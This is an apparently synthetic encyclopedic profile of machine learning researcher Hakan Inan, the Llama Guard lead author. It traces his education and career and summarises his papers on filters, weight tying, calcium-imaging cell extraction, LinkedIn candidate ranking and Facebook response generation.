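# Hakan Inan: machine learning researcher and lead author of Llama Guard

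## Education, posts and current role in the public record

Hakan Inan is a machine learning researcher, best known as the first author of the paper that introduced Llama Guard in December 2023. Llama Guard is a model from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that checks what people send to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. It began as a language model, which assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one) given the text before it. Inan and ten colleagues fine-tuned the model, training it further on data for a particular task, to make it a classifier that sorts text into safe and unsafe.

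Inan came to that work through electrical engineering and neuroscience. Most public information about this route comes from Inan's papers and the addresses printed on them. The longest list of these papers is the *Hakan Inan* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. It covers 2014 to 2024 and names every co-author, but it doesn't include employers and was last updated in September 2024. It also omits Inan's work in biology, including a 2021 preprint that offers evidence about when Inan left Stanford.

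### Ankara and Stanford

The only direct source for Inan's education is Inan's own page, *Hakan Inan*, on a Stanford web server. It lists a B.S. in electrical engineering from Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara and describes Inan as a Ph.D. candidate in electrical engineering at Stanford. Inan belonged to Mark Schnitzer's research group and built software for calcium imaging, a technique that films the activity of brain cells. The page is undated and gives no years for either degree. It probably dates from about November 2016 or later, because its research highlights include improving language models, and Inan's first paper on language models came out as a preprint that month. However, Inan may have worked on the subject long before publishing.

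The earliest dated item is a signal processing paper by Candan and Inan (2014), *A unified framework for derivation and implementation of Savitzky–Golay filters*. A Savitzky–Golay filter smooths a noisy series of measurements by fitting a low-degree polynomial to the points in each short window and replacing the middle point with the fitted value. Because the arithmetic is the same in every window, each smoothed value is a fixed weighted sum of neighbouring points.

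With a window of five points and a parabola as the curve, the weights are −3, 12, 17, 12 and −3, each divided by 35. For example, the parabola $n^2$, centred on zero, has the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and their weighted sum is exactly 0, the parabola's true value in the middle. The filter leaves a noise-free parabola unchanged and averages away part of any noise added to it.

Engineers had usually designed these filters separately for each use. Candan and Inan started instead from what the weights have to achieve. Call the weights $h[n]$, with $n$ running from $-N$ to $N$, and let $L$ be the highest degree of polynomial that the filter must preserve. Then the weights must satisfy

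$\sum_n h[n] = 1$ and $\sum_n n^k h[n] = 0$ for every $k$ from 1 to $L$.

When the window has more points than there are conditions, many sets of weights pass this test. One of them gives the middle point a weight of 1 and all the others 0, which removes no noise. The paper's central result is that the set with the smallest sum of squares is the Savitzky–Golay smoothing filter. Any two solutions differ by a set of weights that gives zero on every polynomial up to degree $L$, and the smallest solution contains no such component. Its weights must therefore lie on a polynomial of degree $L$ or less, and only one solution does.

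The sum of squared weights is also the fraction of the noise variance that gets through the filter, if the noise is independent from one point to the next. The Savitzky–Golay filter therefore lets through the least noise of any filter that preserves the polynomials. In the five-point example, about 49% of the variance remains.

Posing the problem this way lets an engineer get a filter that estimates a slope, an integral or a value between two samples by changing the right-hand sides of the equations, with no new derivation. The smoothing filter also takes less computation, because most of the arithmetic reduces to differences between neighbouring points, which need only doubling and halving. For even $L$, the number of true multiplications per output falls from $N + 1$ to $N - L/2$. Candan and Inan tried this on five seconds of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, where a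 21-point filter needed six multiplications rather than eleven. They acknowledge that for some other filters in the family there can be no reduction.

They also tested how to choose the degree, using four increasingly narrow bumps with artificial noise added. On the broadest bump, plain averaging did best, with a total error of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for a parabola and 0.77 for a fourth-degree curve. On the narrowest, averaging flattened the signal and its error rose to 1.03, while the parabola's was 0.16 and the fourth-degree curve's was 0.19. A more flexible curve follows the signal better but also lets more noise through, so the best degree depends on the data.

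This paper's first page lists Candan at METU and Inan at Stanford. The journal received the manuscript in September 2013 and put the final version online in April 2014. Inan was therefore at Stanford by April 2014 and perhaps by September 2013, though authors sometimes update their affiliations during revision. Candan had published on related filters in 2007 and 2011, and Inan's first degree was from METU. It is a fair guess that the two began the work in Ankara, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

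Two of Inan's papers were published in 2017, during the Stanford years. *Robust Estimation of Neural Signals in Calcium Imaging*, written with Erdogdu and Schnitzer, presents a method for picking out brain cells in noisy videos and lists Inan's affiliation as Stanford. The other, written with Khashayar Khosravi and Richard Socher, is the language modelling paper that had appeared as a preprint in 2016. It concerns weight tying, the use of one matrix both to represent a model's input words and to score the words it might predict.

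Inan probably finished the doctorate, but the sources establish only doctoral study. The best evidence for the degree is a software page for the Schnitzer Lab's *EXTRACT*, which credits the code mainly to "Dr. Hakan Inan and Fatih Dinc". Dinc gets no title in the same sentence, so the writer probably used "Dr." deliberately. Still, a title on a software page is weak evidence, and the page gives no year for the degree. Web searches turn up no Stanford thesis by Inan, although the university's catalogue may hold one.

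### LinkedIn, Facebook and Meta

Inan's first recorded work in industry was an internship at LinkedIn. It led to a paper on searching for job candidates, *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn*, which lists Inan second of nine authors, according to dblp. dblp dates the paper to 2018, so the internship took place in 2018 or earlier.

By November 2020 Inan had a Facebook address, which appears on *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG*, a paper about natural language generation (NLG), or systems that generate text. Its twelve authors are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show who did how much. The paper does not give a starting date, and Inan could have joined the company at any point between the LinkedIn internship and that autumn.

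In March 2021, Inan, Schmuckermair and colleagues (2021) posted *Fast and statistically robust cell extraction from large-scale neural calcium imaging datasets*, the preprint describing EXTRACT. It gives Inan's address as Stanford and lists Inan and Schnitzer as corresponding authors. Taken at face value, this address and the earlier Facebook one would mean that Inan went to Facebook and returned to the laboratory within four months.

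That reading is probably wrong. An affiliation on a paper may show where an author did the work, which can be some years before the paper appears. The Stanford preprint continues the line of research that Inan, Erdogdu and Schnitzer had published in 2017. In March 2021, the month the preprint came out, Inan and Vikas Bhardwaj, a Facebook colleague who had also signed the Facebook paper, were among the co-authors of a paper on answering questions in conversation. Inan may have kept some tie to Stanford at the time, but the two addresses can be explained without one. A later paper, which the Schnitzer Lab cites as "Dinc & Inan et al., 2024", shows that Inan's name stayed on the project but is weak evidence of where Inan was working in 2024.

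Facebook's parent company took the name Meta in October 2021, so the next change of address does not necessarily mean a change of employer. dblp lists a 2022 paper on summarizing documents by Inan, Rashi Rungta and Yashar Mehdad. In July 2023 Inan was one of 68 authors on the paper about Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. The Llama Guard paper, published that December, lists Inan first among eleven authors, with the affiliation "GenAI at Meta". Rungta also co-wrote that paper, as did three other Llama 2 authors: Yuning Mao, Brian Fuller and Madian Khabsa. This overlap is good evidence that the Hakan Inan named on the 2022 and 2023 papers is the same person.

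There is less evidence of this kind that the Stanford student and the Meta researcher are the same person, since Inan is the only author the two groups of papers share. But dblp lists both groups under one person, and the subject fits, since Inan's page as a doctoral student already mentions an interest in language models.

Inan's last confirmed affiliation is GenAI at Meta, in December 2023. dblp lists a 2024 workshop paper on language models for audio, but Inan and six co-authors had already released it as a preprint in November 2023, so it does not show where Inan worked in 2024. Inan's current post is unknown and may have changed in the three years since the last confirmed affiliation, through a move to another team or employer.

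### Namesakes and unreliable profiles

Hakan Inan is easy to confuse with Huseyin Atahan Inan, a different person with the same surname and first initial. Both did doctoral study at Stanford and went on to work on language models at large companies. According to Microsoft's *Huseyin Atahan Inan*, he is a principal researcher there, adapts large language models to particular fields, has worked on privacy in machine learning, and received a Stanford Ph.D. in 2020. An older Stanford University page, *Huseyin Inan*, lists him as a doctoral student in information theory with an office in the electrical engineering building.

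The Stanford doctorate awarded in 2020 is Huseyin Inan's and should not fill the gap in Hakan Inan's record. The date adds to the confusion between the two because Hakan Inan's Facebook address first appears that year, so the degree would fit his career.

A second Hakan Inan was also at Stanford. He is the first author of *Photonic crystals* (Inan, Poyraz and colleagues, 2017), a review of light-based medical sensors from Utkan Demirci's laboratory at the medical school. According to his biography in the journal, he held a master's degree and a Ph.D. in nanotechnology, joined Demirci's laboratory in 2014 as a visiting graduate student, and was a postdoctoral fellow when the review appeared online in November 2016. He had also taught for twelve years, mostly chemistry and biochemistry. This background does not match that of the Llama Guard author, a METU graduate who studied electrical engineering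 in Schnitzer's group.

Automatic profiles have merged the two. The Rankless profile *Hakan Inan*, built on the open publication database OpenAlex, attributes 15 papers and 734 citations to one scholar and lists both Demirci and Schnitzer as co-authors. It classifies four of the papers as biomedical engineering and three as artificial intelligence. The review of sensors alone could account for a good share of the citations, so the total is not a useful measure of either person's influence.

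dblp has none of the sensor papers. That is a small point in its favour, though a computer science bibliography would be unlikely to index a chemistry journal in the first place.

Listings under Inan's name include "The Llama 4 Herd", a compilation of public reports about Llama 4, a later family of models from Meta. It is not the developers' own account, and it is not evidence that Inan helped build Llama 4 or was still at Meta when the company released it.

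## Stanford research: theory tested by experiment

At Stanford, Inan worked on predicting the next word in a text and, separately, on picking out individual brain cells in a film. The approach was much the same in both, and similar to that of the earlier filter paper with Candan. Inan and co-authors wrote down an idealised version of the problem, derived a method from it, and then ran experiments to see how well the method worked on messier data.

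### Tying word vectors and word classifiers

The language work began in spring 2016, when Inan and Khashayar Khosravi, also at Stanford, wrote a report called "Improved learning through augmenting the loss" for the university's course on deep learning for language. With Richard Socher of Salesforce Research, they developed it into a paper for ICLR 2017, a machine learning conference.

In *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016) wanted to improve recurrent neural networks, a common kind of language model at the time. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state, $h_t$, after each word. Two large matrices connect this state to the vocabulary. The embedding matrix $L$ has a column for each word, called its word embedding, which is the vector that represents the word when the model reads it. The output projection $W$ has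 a row for each word, and multiplying $W$ by $h_t$ gives every word a score as the possible next word. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Inan and his co-authors saw two problems with this design. Each word has separate, unlinked entries in $L$ and $W$, although both represent the same word. Training also scores a model only on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If that word is "august", two models that gave it the same probability receive the same penalty, even if one leaned towards "september" and the other towards "the".

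Their remedy for the second problem was an extra loss, a loss being the penalty that training tries to reduce. They took the embedding of the correct next word, $u_t$, and compared it with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary, using the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. This gives a softer target than a single right answer:

$\tilde{y}_t = \text{softmax}(L^T u_t / \tau)$

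The matching version of the model's own prediction is $\hat{y}_t = \text{softmax}(W h_t / \tau)$. The extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they are identical. Training minimises the usual loss plus some multiple of this one. Raising the "temperature" $\tau$ flattens both distributions. If "september" has an embedding close to that of "august", the model now gets some credit for predicting it. But the embeddings are learned during training, so the target may be uninformative at first.

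Tying came out of asking what the extra loss does at a high temperature. When $\tau$ is large the exponents are small, and $\exp(x)$ is roughly $1 + x$. If the inner products average out to zero, the gradient of the extra loss with respect to the score of word $i$ becomes

$\frac{1}{\tau^2 |V|} (W h_t - L^T u_t)_i$

where $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. So the extra loss pushes the model's scores, $W h_t$, towards the similarity scores, $L^T u_t$. Suppose that training succeeds perfectly and the two are equal for every example. Given enough varied examples, the columns of $W$ and of $L^T$ must then span the same space, which means that $W = L^T A$ for some square matrix $A$. But $L^T A h_t$ is just $L^T$ applied to a different internal state, $A h_t$. If the network can learn to produce that state by itself, there is no need for $A$, and one can set $W = L^T$ from the start.

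This argument assumes several conditions that ordinary training doesn't meet. The embeddings and the internal state must have the same number of dimensions, the extra loss must be the only loss, and the model must reach zero training loss. $L$ and $W$ must also have full rank, because a model whose vectors were all zero would have an extra loss of zero without having learned anything.

Even if all this holds, the derivation only goes as far as $W = L^T A$. The authors did not prove that a recurrent network can absorb $A$ while also carrying its internal state forward to the next word. They also did not prove that tying lowers the error on new text under the ordinary loss, which has to be tested by experiment.

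To check the theory itself, Inan and colleagues first trained a two-layer network on 20,000 consecutive words from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then measured the distance between the space spanned by $L^T$ and the space spanned by $W$, which is 0 when the spaces coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. With the ordinary loss alone, the distance was almost 1. It fell quickly as they mixed in more of the extra loss, and reached about 0.06 when they used only the extra loss. They set the temperature to 10 in this test, but even a temperature of 2 brought the spaces fairly close.

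This is good evidence for the mechanism. It also shows that ordinary training does not bring the two matrices together, so the theory cannot justify tying in a model that uses only the ordinary loss. Inan and his coauthors also had to fix the scale of the embedding matrix, because training on the extra loss alone was otherwise difficult. The all-zero problem may have caused this difficulty.

The more practical test was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts test text. A perplexity of 70 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 70 words. Inan and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on the Penn Treebank and two on Wikitext-2, a collection with about twice as much text. They lacked the computing power to run every version of the large network on Wikitext-2. The test perplexities were as follows:

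| Data and network | Baseline | Extra loss | Tying | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, small (200 units) | 87.3 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Penn Treebank, medium (650 units) | 77.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| Penn Treebank, large (1,500 units) | 72.6 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Wikitext-2, small | 105.9 | 103.8 | 100.5 | 98.9 |
| Wikitext-2, medium | 95.3 | 93.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |

Both changes improved results in every test. In the large network, tying alone gives 3.6 of the 4.1 points of improvement. The extra loss does more for the small network on the Penn Treebank, where adding tying brings almost no further improvement. The paper gives no range over repeated runs for any figure, so a difference as small as that between 82.9 and 82.7 means little.

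Inan and his coauthors suspected that the extra loss helps most when data is scarce, and they tested this by splitting Wikitext-2 in half. The extra loss improved the small network by 2.1 points on the full set and by 5.5 and 4.9 points on the two halves, which fits their explanation.

Tying also makes the model smaller. The large Penn Treebank network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1,500 dimensions, so each of the two matrices holds 15 million numbers. Removing one cuts the model from 66 million parameters to 51 million. With both changes, this single network reached 68.5, slightly better than the 68.7 of an earlier ensemble of 38 large networks with 2.51 billion parameters in total.

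Inan and colleagues also printed example predictions. In one passage, about oil refineries preparing for "driving season in july and", the next word is "august". The large baseline network ranked "the" first and didn't have "august" among its ten most likely words. The network with both changes ranked "august" first, at 8%, and also had "september" on its list. The examples are hand-picked, but they show the kind of behaviour the extra loss was meant to produce.

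### Press and Wolf, and a later criticism

Ofir Press and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University proposed tying at about the same time. They posted their preprint, *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, in August 2016, three months before Inan, Khosravi and Socher posted theirs. Tying lowered the perplexity of their large Penn Treebank network from 78.4 to 74.3, with the same reduction of 15 million parameters. They also tied weights in translation models, which kept about the same quality with 28% fewer parameters, or 52% fewer when the source-language matrix shared the weights too.

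The spring 2016 course report came before either preprint. Press and Wolf describe Inan's group as working "independently and concurrently", and Inan and colleagues also call the Tel Aviv preprint concurrent. Both papers list the same best result, a perplexity of 66.0 from a tied version of a network by Julian Zilly and colleagues. According to a footnote by Inan's group, that model followed from the course report. It seems fair to credit both groups with showing that tying works, though both cite earlier language models by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton that already had sharing built in.

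Inan and colleagues called the rival work "purely empirical", which is a little harsh on the current version of the paper, because in it Press and Wolf analyze how training changes each matrix. In an untied model, each step updates only the current word's input embedding but every word's output entries. They concluded that a shared matrix should end up more like an output projection than a set of input embeddings, and their measurements supported this.

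Two years later, Gulordava, Aina and Boleda (2018) criticised the requirement of equal dimensions in *How to represent a word and predict it, too*. They pointed out that tying pulls the internal state towards the next word's embedding, while the network also needs that state to store information about earlier words. They added a matrix between the state and the shared embeddings, so the two can differ in size. This matrix is in effect the $A$ that Inan's group had derived and then left for the network to learn.

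On the Penn Treebank, the added matrix lowered the tied models' perplexity only slightly, for example from 76.1 to 75.5 at 600 units. On a Wikipedia collection with 50,000 distinct words, perplexity fell more, from 39.7 to 37.9. There, Gulordava and colleagues could also halve the embedding size and still reach 38.5, with 20 million parameters instead of 36 million. Their results suggest that dropping $A$ did hurt performance. On the Penn Treebank, the loss was small compared with the gain from tying, which had cut perplexity from 81.3 to 76.1 at 600 units. On the Wikipedia collection, the loss was larger than the gain from tying, which had only cut perplexity from 40.0 to 39.7.

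### Which models still tie their weights

Weight tying was designed for recurrent networks but became standard in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, including early ones such as GPT-2 and BERT. Among recent models with public weights, the choice depends largely on size. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report that the Qwen3 family ties weights in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion upwards. OLMo 2 and 3 are untied at every size, as are Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as models that still tie weights.

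Part of the reason is that tying saves proportionally much less in a large model. The two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters in Pythia 70M but only about 9% in Pythia 2.8B. Tying may also do some harm. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. After they aligned the matrices as well as a linear map allows, the tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output projection and 0.525 to its input embeddings. Early in training, the signal from the output side is much stronger and shapes the shared matrix, so the first layers have to work with embeddings shaped mainly for output. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, so tying wasn't the only difference between them. But strengthening the input side's signal during training reduced the bias toward the output side, which supports the explanation.

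Press and Wolf had found the same in recurrent networks. The finding also conflicts with Inan's derivation, in which the output projection moves towards the word embeddings.

Later papers also differ in whom they credit for weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* attributes it to Press and Wolf alone. Lopardo and colleagues name only Press and Wolf in their introduction but add Inan's group later in the paper.

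### Robust estimation in calcium imaging

Inan's other main project at Stanford was the software for calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a fluorescent indicator that brightens when they are active. To use a film of these neurons, a neuroscientist needs each cell's shape and a trace of its activity over time. Inan's co-authors on the 2017 paper were Mark Schnitzer, who was also affiliated with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and Murat Erdogdu, whose listed affiliations were Microsoft Research and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto.

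Most existing programs relied on least squares, which picks the signal that minimizes the squared errors. This works very well when errors follow a normal distribution, with highs and lows equally likely and large errors rare. Calcium films also contain stray light from out-of-focus cells, from overlapping neighbours that the program has missed, and from neuropil, the tangle of nerve fibres around the cell bodies. Because light adds up, this contamination can only make a pixel brighter than it should be, sometimes much brighter.

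Inan and colleagues built this asymmetry into their model of the noise. A fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the readings have normally distributed noise. The rest have positive contamination, which can follow any pattern and be any size above some threshold. They then used robust estimation, the branch of statistics concerned with estimates that a few grossly wrong data points cannot distort.

Their estimator is a one-sided version of one that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Think of each reading as pulling on the estimate. Under least squares the pull equals the distance between the reading and the estimate, so one extreme reading can drag the estimate a long way. The one-sided Huber estimator puts a cap, $\kappa$, on upward pulls only. For a reading at distance $r$ from the estimate, the pull is

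$\psi(r) = r$ if $r < \kappa$, and $\psi(r) = \kappa$ if $r \geq \kappa$.

The estimate is the value at which all the pulls add up to zero. Low readings keep their full pull because, in this model, only ordinary noise produces them.

For example, the readings −1, 0, 0, 1 and 10 have a mean of 2, which is higher than four of the five readings. With a cap of 1, the robust estimate is 0.25. At that value, the first four readings pull by −1.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, and the reading of 10 pulls by only 1, so the pulls add up to zero. If the last reading were 1,000, the mean would rise to 200, but the robust estimate would still be 0.25.

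The paper's solver finds this value by repeatedly taking the least-squares answer and subtracting the effect of whatever exceeds the cap. In this example, it starts from the mean, 2, and then gives 0.6, 0.32 and 0.264, approaching 0.25. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of gradient descent, the simplest standard method, but the solver needed far fewer steps in the paper's simulation.

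The right cap depends on the amount of contamination. Capping also weakens the upward pull of ordinary noise, and this alone would make the estimate too low. The right cap makes this effect exactly offset the upward pull of the contamination. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's formula pairs a cap of 1 with contamination in about 8% of readings.

With the matching cap, the estimator has no bias in large samples if the contamination always exceeds the cap. Inan and colleagues proved that it also has the smallest worst-case variance of any estimator in which a higher reading never pulls less than a lower one. The median, a more familiar defence against outliers, does worse here because it treats high and low errors alike, so it drifts upwards as contamination grows.

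They expect the method to have little advantage in films where the signal is very weak compared with the noise, because a low cap leads to serious underestimates and a high cap makes the method behave more like least squares.

To find cells, the program, EXTRACT, treats the film as the product of two matrices, one holding the cells' shapes and the other their activity. It holds one fixed while it estimates the other, then swaps. The paper compares EXTRACT with two widely used methods, CNMF and ICA, scoring the activity traces by the area under a curve that plots correctly detected events against false alarms. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

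In simulated films where the programs started with only some of the true cells, EXTRACT beat CNMF throughout, and the gap grew as more cells were missing. In one example with 40% of the cells supplied, EXTRACT scored 0.99 and CNMF 0.92. In an example film with neuropil activity from real recordings mixed in, EXTRACT scored 0.96, CNMF 0.91 and ICA 0.88. All three started from CNMF's initial guesses in that test to keep the comparison fair. In a real film of a mouse hippocampus, human annotators accepted 476 of EXTRACT's cells as genuine, compared with 272 of CNMF's and 329 of ICA's.

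One conference reviewer of the paper by Inan and colleagues thought the framework was closely related to CNMF with a robust loss, and had reservations because accuracy seemed to fall with each round of estimation. The published paper describes some decline as expected in that test, because when cells are missing, errors in the shapes feed into the activity traces and back again. EXTRACT was still less affected by this than CNMF.

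### EXTRACT and its use

In a 2021 preprint, Inan and colleagues turned the method into a tool for much larger recordings, which can reach 10 terabytes or more. The program adjusts the cap for each frame of the film and runs on graphics processors. It processed recordings up to ten times faster than the microscope made them, and it processed 94 public datasets from the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, in one day.

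The preprint also includes a more direct test of the theory than the comparisons with rival programs, which differ from EXTRACT in many ways. The authors ran the cell-finding stage on three overlapping simulated neurons, once with the robust loss and once with least squares. The robust version identified all three accurately. With least squares, activity leaked from one cell's trace into another's, and the leakage built up as the program ran. In recordings from live mice, EXTRACT's traces also predicted the animal's location more accurately than traces from earlier algorithms.

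A revised preprint followed in 2024. In *EXTRACT-public*, Dinc asks users of the software to cite that preprint and the 2017 conference paper, and lists no journal version, so the fullest account of EXTRACT may still be a preprint.

Other researchers have used EXTRACT, though it is hard to say how widely. The Schnitzer Lab tool appears in a list of software for Neurodata Without Borders, a shared format for neuroscience data. The dataset paper *Responses of pyramidal cell somata and apical dendrites in mouse visual cortex* describes using EXTRACT to trace dendrites, the branches of a neuron, because it can pick out shapes that don't look like cell bodies. The researchers kept to the Allen Institute's usual method for the cell bodies. Their use of EXTRACT may not have been fully independent, since Jérôme Lecoq, a co-author of the 2021 preprint, was affiliated with the Allen Institute.

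*Long-term optical imaging of the spinal cord in awake, behaving animals* reports that ICA often merged neighbouring cells. The team also tried EXTRACT and CELLMax, a program based on maximum likelihood, and considered both good at keeping cells apart. The results in the paper's figures come from CELLMax.

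## Systems built for products at LinkedIn and Facebook

At LinkedIn and Facebook, a method had to score well and also be small, fast and reliable enough to run in a product. As far as the papers show, some of the methods Inan worked on there did not reach a product.

### Ranking candidates for recruiters

Recruiters use LinkedIn Recruiter to search for people to hire. They describe the person they want, get a ranked list of LinkedIn members and can message them. Ideally, the list starts with people whom the recruiter will want to contact and who will accept the message. In *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018), Ramanath, Inan and colleagues tried to improve the ranking with neural networks. Inan, then an intern, was one of four authors who contributed equally, according to a footnote.

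LinkedIn already had a ranker that added up the outputs of many small decision trees. Such a ranker treats each skill or company as an arbitrary ID number, which carries no information about which companies are alike. The team therefore learned a vector for each ID, similar to a word embedding. They built a network in which, for example, two companies are linked more strongly the more members have worked at both. They then trained the vectors so that strongly linked companies were close together. This helps a search find suitable people whose profiles don't contain the exact search terms. KDnuggets' *How LinkedIn Uses Machine Learning in its Recruiter Recommendation Systems* (2020) gives the example of "Data Scientist" and "Machine Learning Engineer", related titles that the tree model had trouble matching.

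The team also compared two ways of training a neural ranker. In pointwise training, the network looks at one candidate at a time and learns to predict whether that person will accept a message. In pairwise training, it looks at two candidates from the same search, one who accepted and one who didn't, and learns to give the first a higher score. If their scores are $s_a$ and $s_b$, a standard pairwise loss is

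$\log(1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)})$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the network reverses them, the loss is about 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so learning that some kinds of search get more replies than others doesn't reduce it. Pointwise training rewards learning this, although it doesn't help order the candidates within a search. LinkedIn had encountered a related problem with its tree models. According to KDnuggets, searches for dentists returned software engineers because the models favoured people who were looking for jobs, and LinkedIn's remedy included pairwise training.

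Pairwise training also improved the neural networks' results in offline tests, which use records of past searches. These tests let a team compare many models with little effort, but they can't measure how recruiters would have reacted to candidates the old ranker never showed them.

The team ran a live test of a more modest change, in which they kept the tree model and added one feature built from the learned vectors. Three measures of how often the ranked candidates accepted messages rose by 2%, 1.8% and 3%. The p-values were high, so these gains could plausibly be due to chance. The paper also reports a 7.5% gain, but that came from an earlier tree model.

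Ramanath and colleagues did not put a full neural ranker into live search. A major obstacle was latency, the time a user waits for an answer. LinkedIn has since overcome this in other products. In *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026), Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues describe a small language model that reorders the top 250 results in People Search and Job Search. They made its ranking more than 75 times faster by removing parts of the model, summarising long texts in advance and reusing computation shared by all candidates in a search. They do not mention Recruiter.

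Pairwise training has also remained in use. When Borisyuk and colleagues added a pairwise loss to their People Search model, its ranking score rose from 0.848 to 0.889, the largest gain among the improvements they listed. This supports the 2018 team's choice of method, though it isn't evidence that the newer system was based on theirs.

### Assistant replies from little data

At Facebook, Inan worked on software that writes a digital assistant's replies. Assistants had usually relied on templates, sentences with blanks for details such as a time or a temperature. Templates are fast and correct but sound stiff, and people have to write new ones for every kind of reply. A neural network can produce more natural sentences, but it needs many human-written examples and sometimes gets the facts wrong.

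Arun, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG*, aimed to reduce the number of training examples for alarms, the time, reminders and weather. They first sorted the examples into buckets of similar cases. For example, a user might ask about reminders to buy milk when the assistant has one for 7 pm, one for tomorrow and one other to mention. A coarse bucket ignores the difference between a clock time and a word like "tomorrow", while a medium one keeps it. A fine bucket also records whether one reminder or several remain, because the wording changes with the number, but it replaces "buy milk" with a placeholder. The 7,163 training examples about alarms fell into only 188 fine buckets, so the network learned little new from most of them.

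One example per bucket was not always enough, because the network could become sensitive to that example's particular values. The team therefore swapped in new values at random during training, so "buy milk" might become "go shopping".

They then used distillation, in which a large model teaches a small one:

1. They fine-tuned BART, a large pretrained network, on the small set of human-written replies.
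2. BART wrote replies to inputs that had none, and the team kept those with the right structure.
3. They trained a small network on these replies and the human-written ones together.
4. They trained the small network further on the human-written replies alone, to correct mistakes it had picked up from BART.

The resulting model was about 2 MB, compared with about 1 GB for a large pretrained one. The table compares these small models with ones trained on all the data. "Correct structure" is the percentage of replies that contain the same pieces of information as the input, arranged in the same way.

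| Subject | Examples in full set | Reported saving | Correct structure, full set | Correct structure, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 7,163 | 97.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Time | 5,530 | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reminders | 9,716 | 92.5% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Weather | 25,390 | 92.5% | 91.4% | 89.8% |

The reported reduction in examples for weather may be overstated. The team used a quarter of the 15,456 fine buckets, or about 3,900 examples, which would be a reduction of about 85%. They also mention using 19,000 fewer examples, which would be a reduction of 75%. Either would still be large.

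The accuracy figures are the best of five training runs, which makes the less stable methods look better than they usually perform. For reminders, a small network trained with random swapping but no distillation reached 96.3%, two points below the distilled one. But its accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 points across the runs, compared with 0.2 for the distilled network. For a company that has to retrain its models and rely on the result, that stability may matter more than the two-point gain in accuracy.

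Arun and colleagues report that human raters judged the small models equal in quality to the large ones. The authors did the rating themselves, checking up to 150 of the hardest cases for each subject except weather. For reminders, they accepted 94.0% of the distilled network's replies and 86.7% of BART's.

Distillation required training three models in sequence and finding inputs for BART to answer, so the team did not consider it worthwhile for every subject. For questions about the time, random swapping alone gave the correct structure in 99.6% of cases with 85% fewer examples. The team recommended trying the simple methods first and stopping once a model was good enough.

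### The check on each reply

In the product, the system checked a reply's structure before using it. The network's input was a tree listing what the reply should contain. For a question about next weekend's weather, one branch might hold a low of 20 and a high of 45, and another might contrast sun on Saturday with rain on Sunday. The network wrote labels for these parts along with the words. If it left out Sunday's rain, the labels would not match the tree, and the system would discard the reply and use a template instead.

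In the team's experience, a reply that failed the check was always wrong, but one that passed could also be wrong. For example, a reply about the time could have the right structure but the wrong tense. The check also allowed some parts to appear in a different order, and human raters found that one of the reminder models put things in the wrong order. They accepted only 84.0% of its replies, although 96.3% of its replies on the full test set had passed the check.

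Ehud Reiter, a researcher in language generation, praised the work in a 2020 blog post, *real world neural nlg*, noting that it had won an Outstanding Paper Award at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. He thought the check was sensible for a consumer product, where occasional mistakes are tolerable, but not for his own field, where accuracy matters most. He also took "production-ready" to mean that the models were not necessarily in use. An anonymous commenter replied that similar models had gone into production, and the paper's abstract supports this. The paper has no live comparison like LinkedIn's, so it is unknown whether users preferred the new replies.

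Inan's contribution is also unknown, because the author list is alphabetical and the paper does not describe who did what. Nine of the twelve authors also co-wrote Heidari, Einolghozati and colleagues (2021), *Getting to Production with Few-shot Natural Language Generation Models*, a follow-up that used pretrained models to work with very few examples. Inan was not a co-author of the follow-up, but that does not indicate what part Inan played in the first paper.

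Even an author list that isn't alphabetical is only a rough guide to who did what. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, while a place in the middle shows little more than that someone contributed. Inan was third of seven authors on another Facebook paper from 2020, *Improving Text-to-Text Pre-trained Models for the Graph-to-Text Task*. It presents ways to turn a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, into sentences, and reports about 35% fewer factual errors than a strong baseline. The author list doesn't show which of these methods were Inan's idea.

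### Questions, long documents and speech

Inan was the fourth of five authors on *Conversational Answer Generation and Factuality for Reading Comprehension Question-Answering* (Peshterliev, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021), a paper on getting voice assistants to answer in full sentences. When asked how many terminals JFK airport has, most systems of the time would copy "six terminals" from a passage of text. The paper's model, AnswerBART, was meant to answer that there are six terminals at the airport. It reads the question and ten passages, ranks the passages by usefulness, and then writes an answer or reports that there isn't one.

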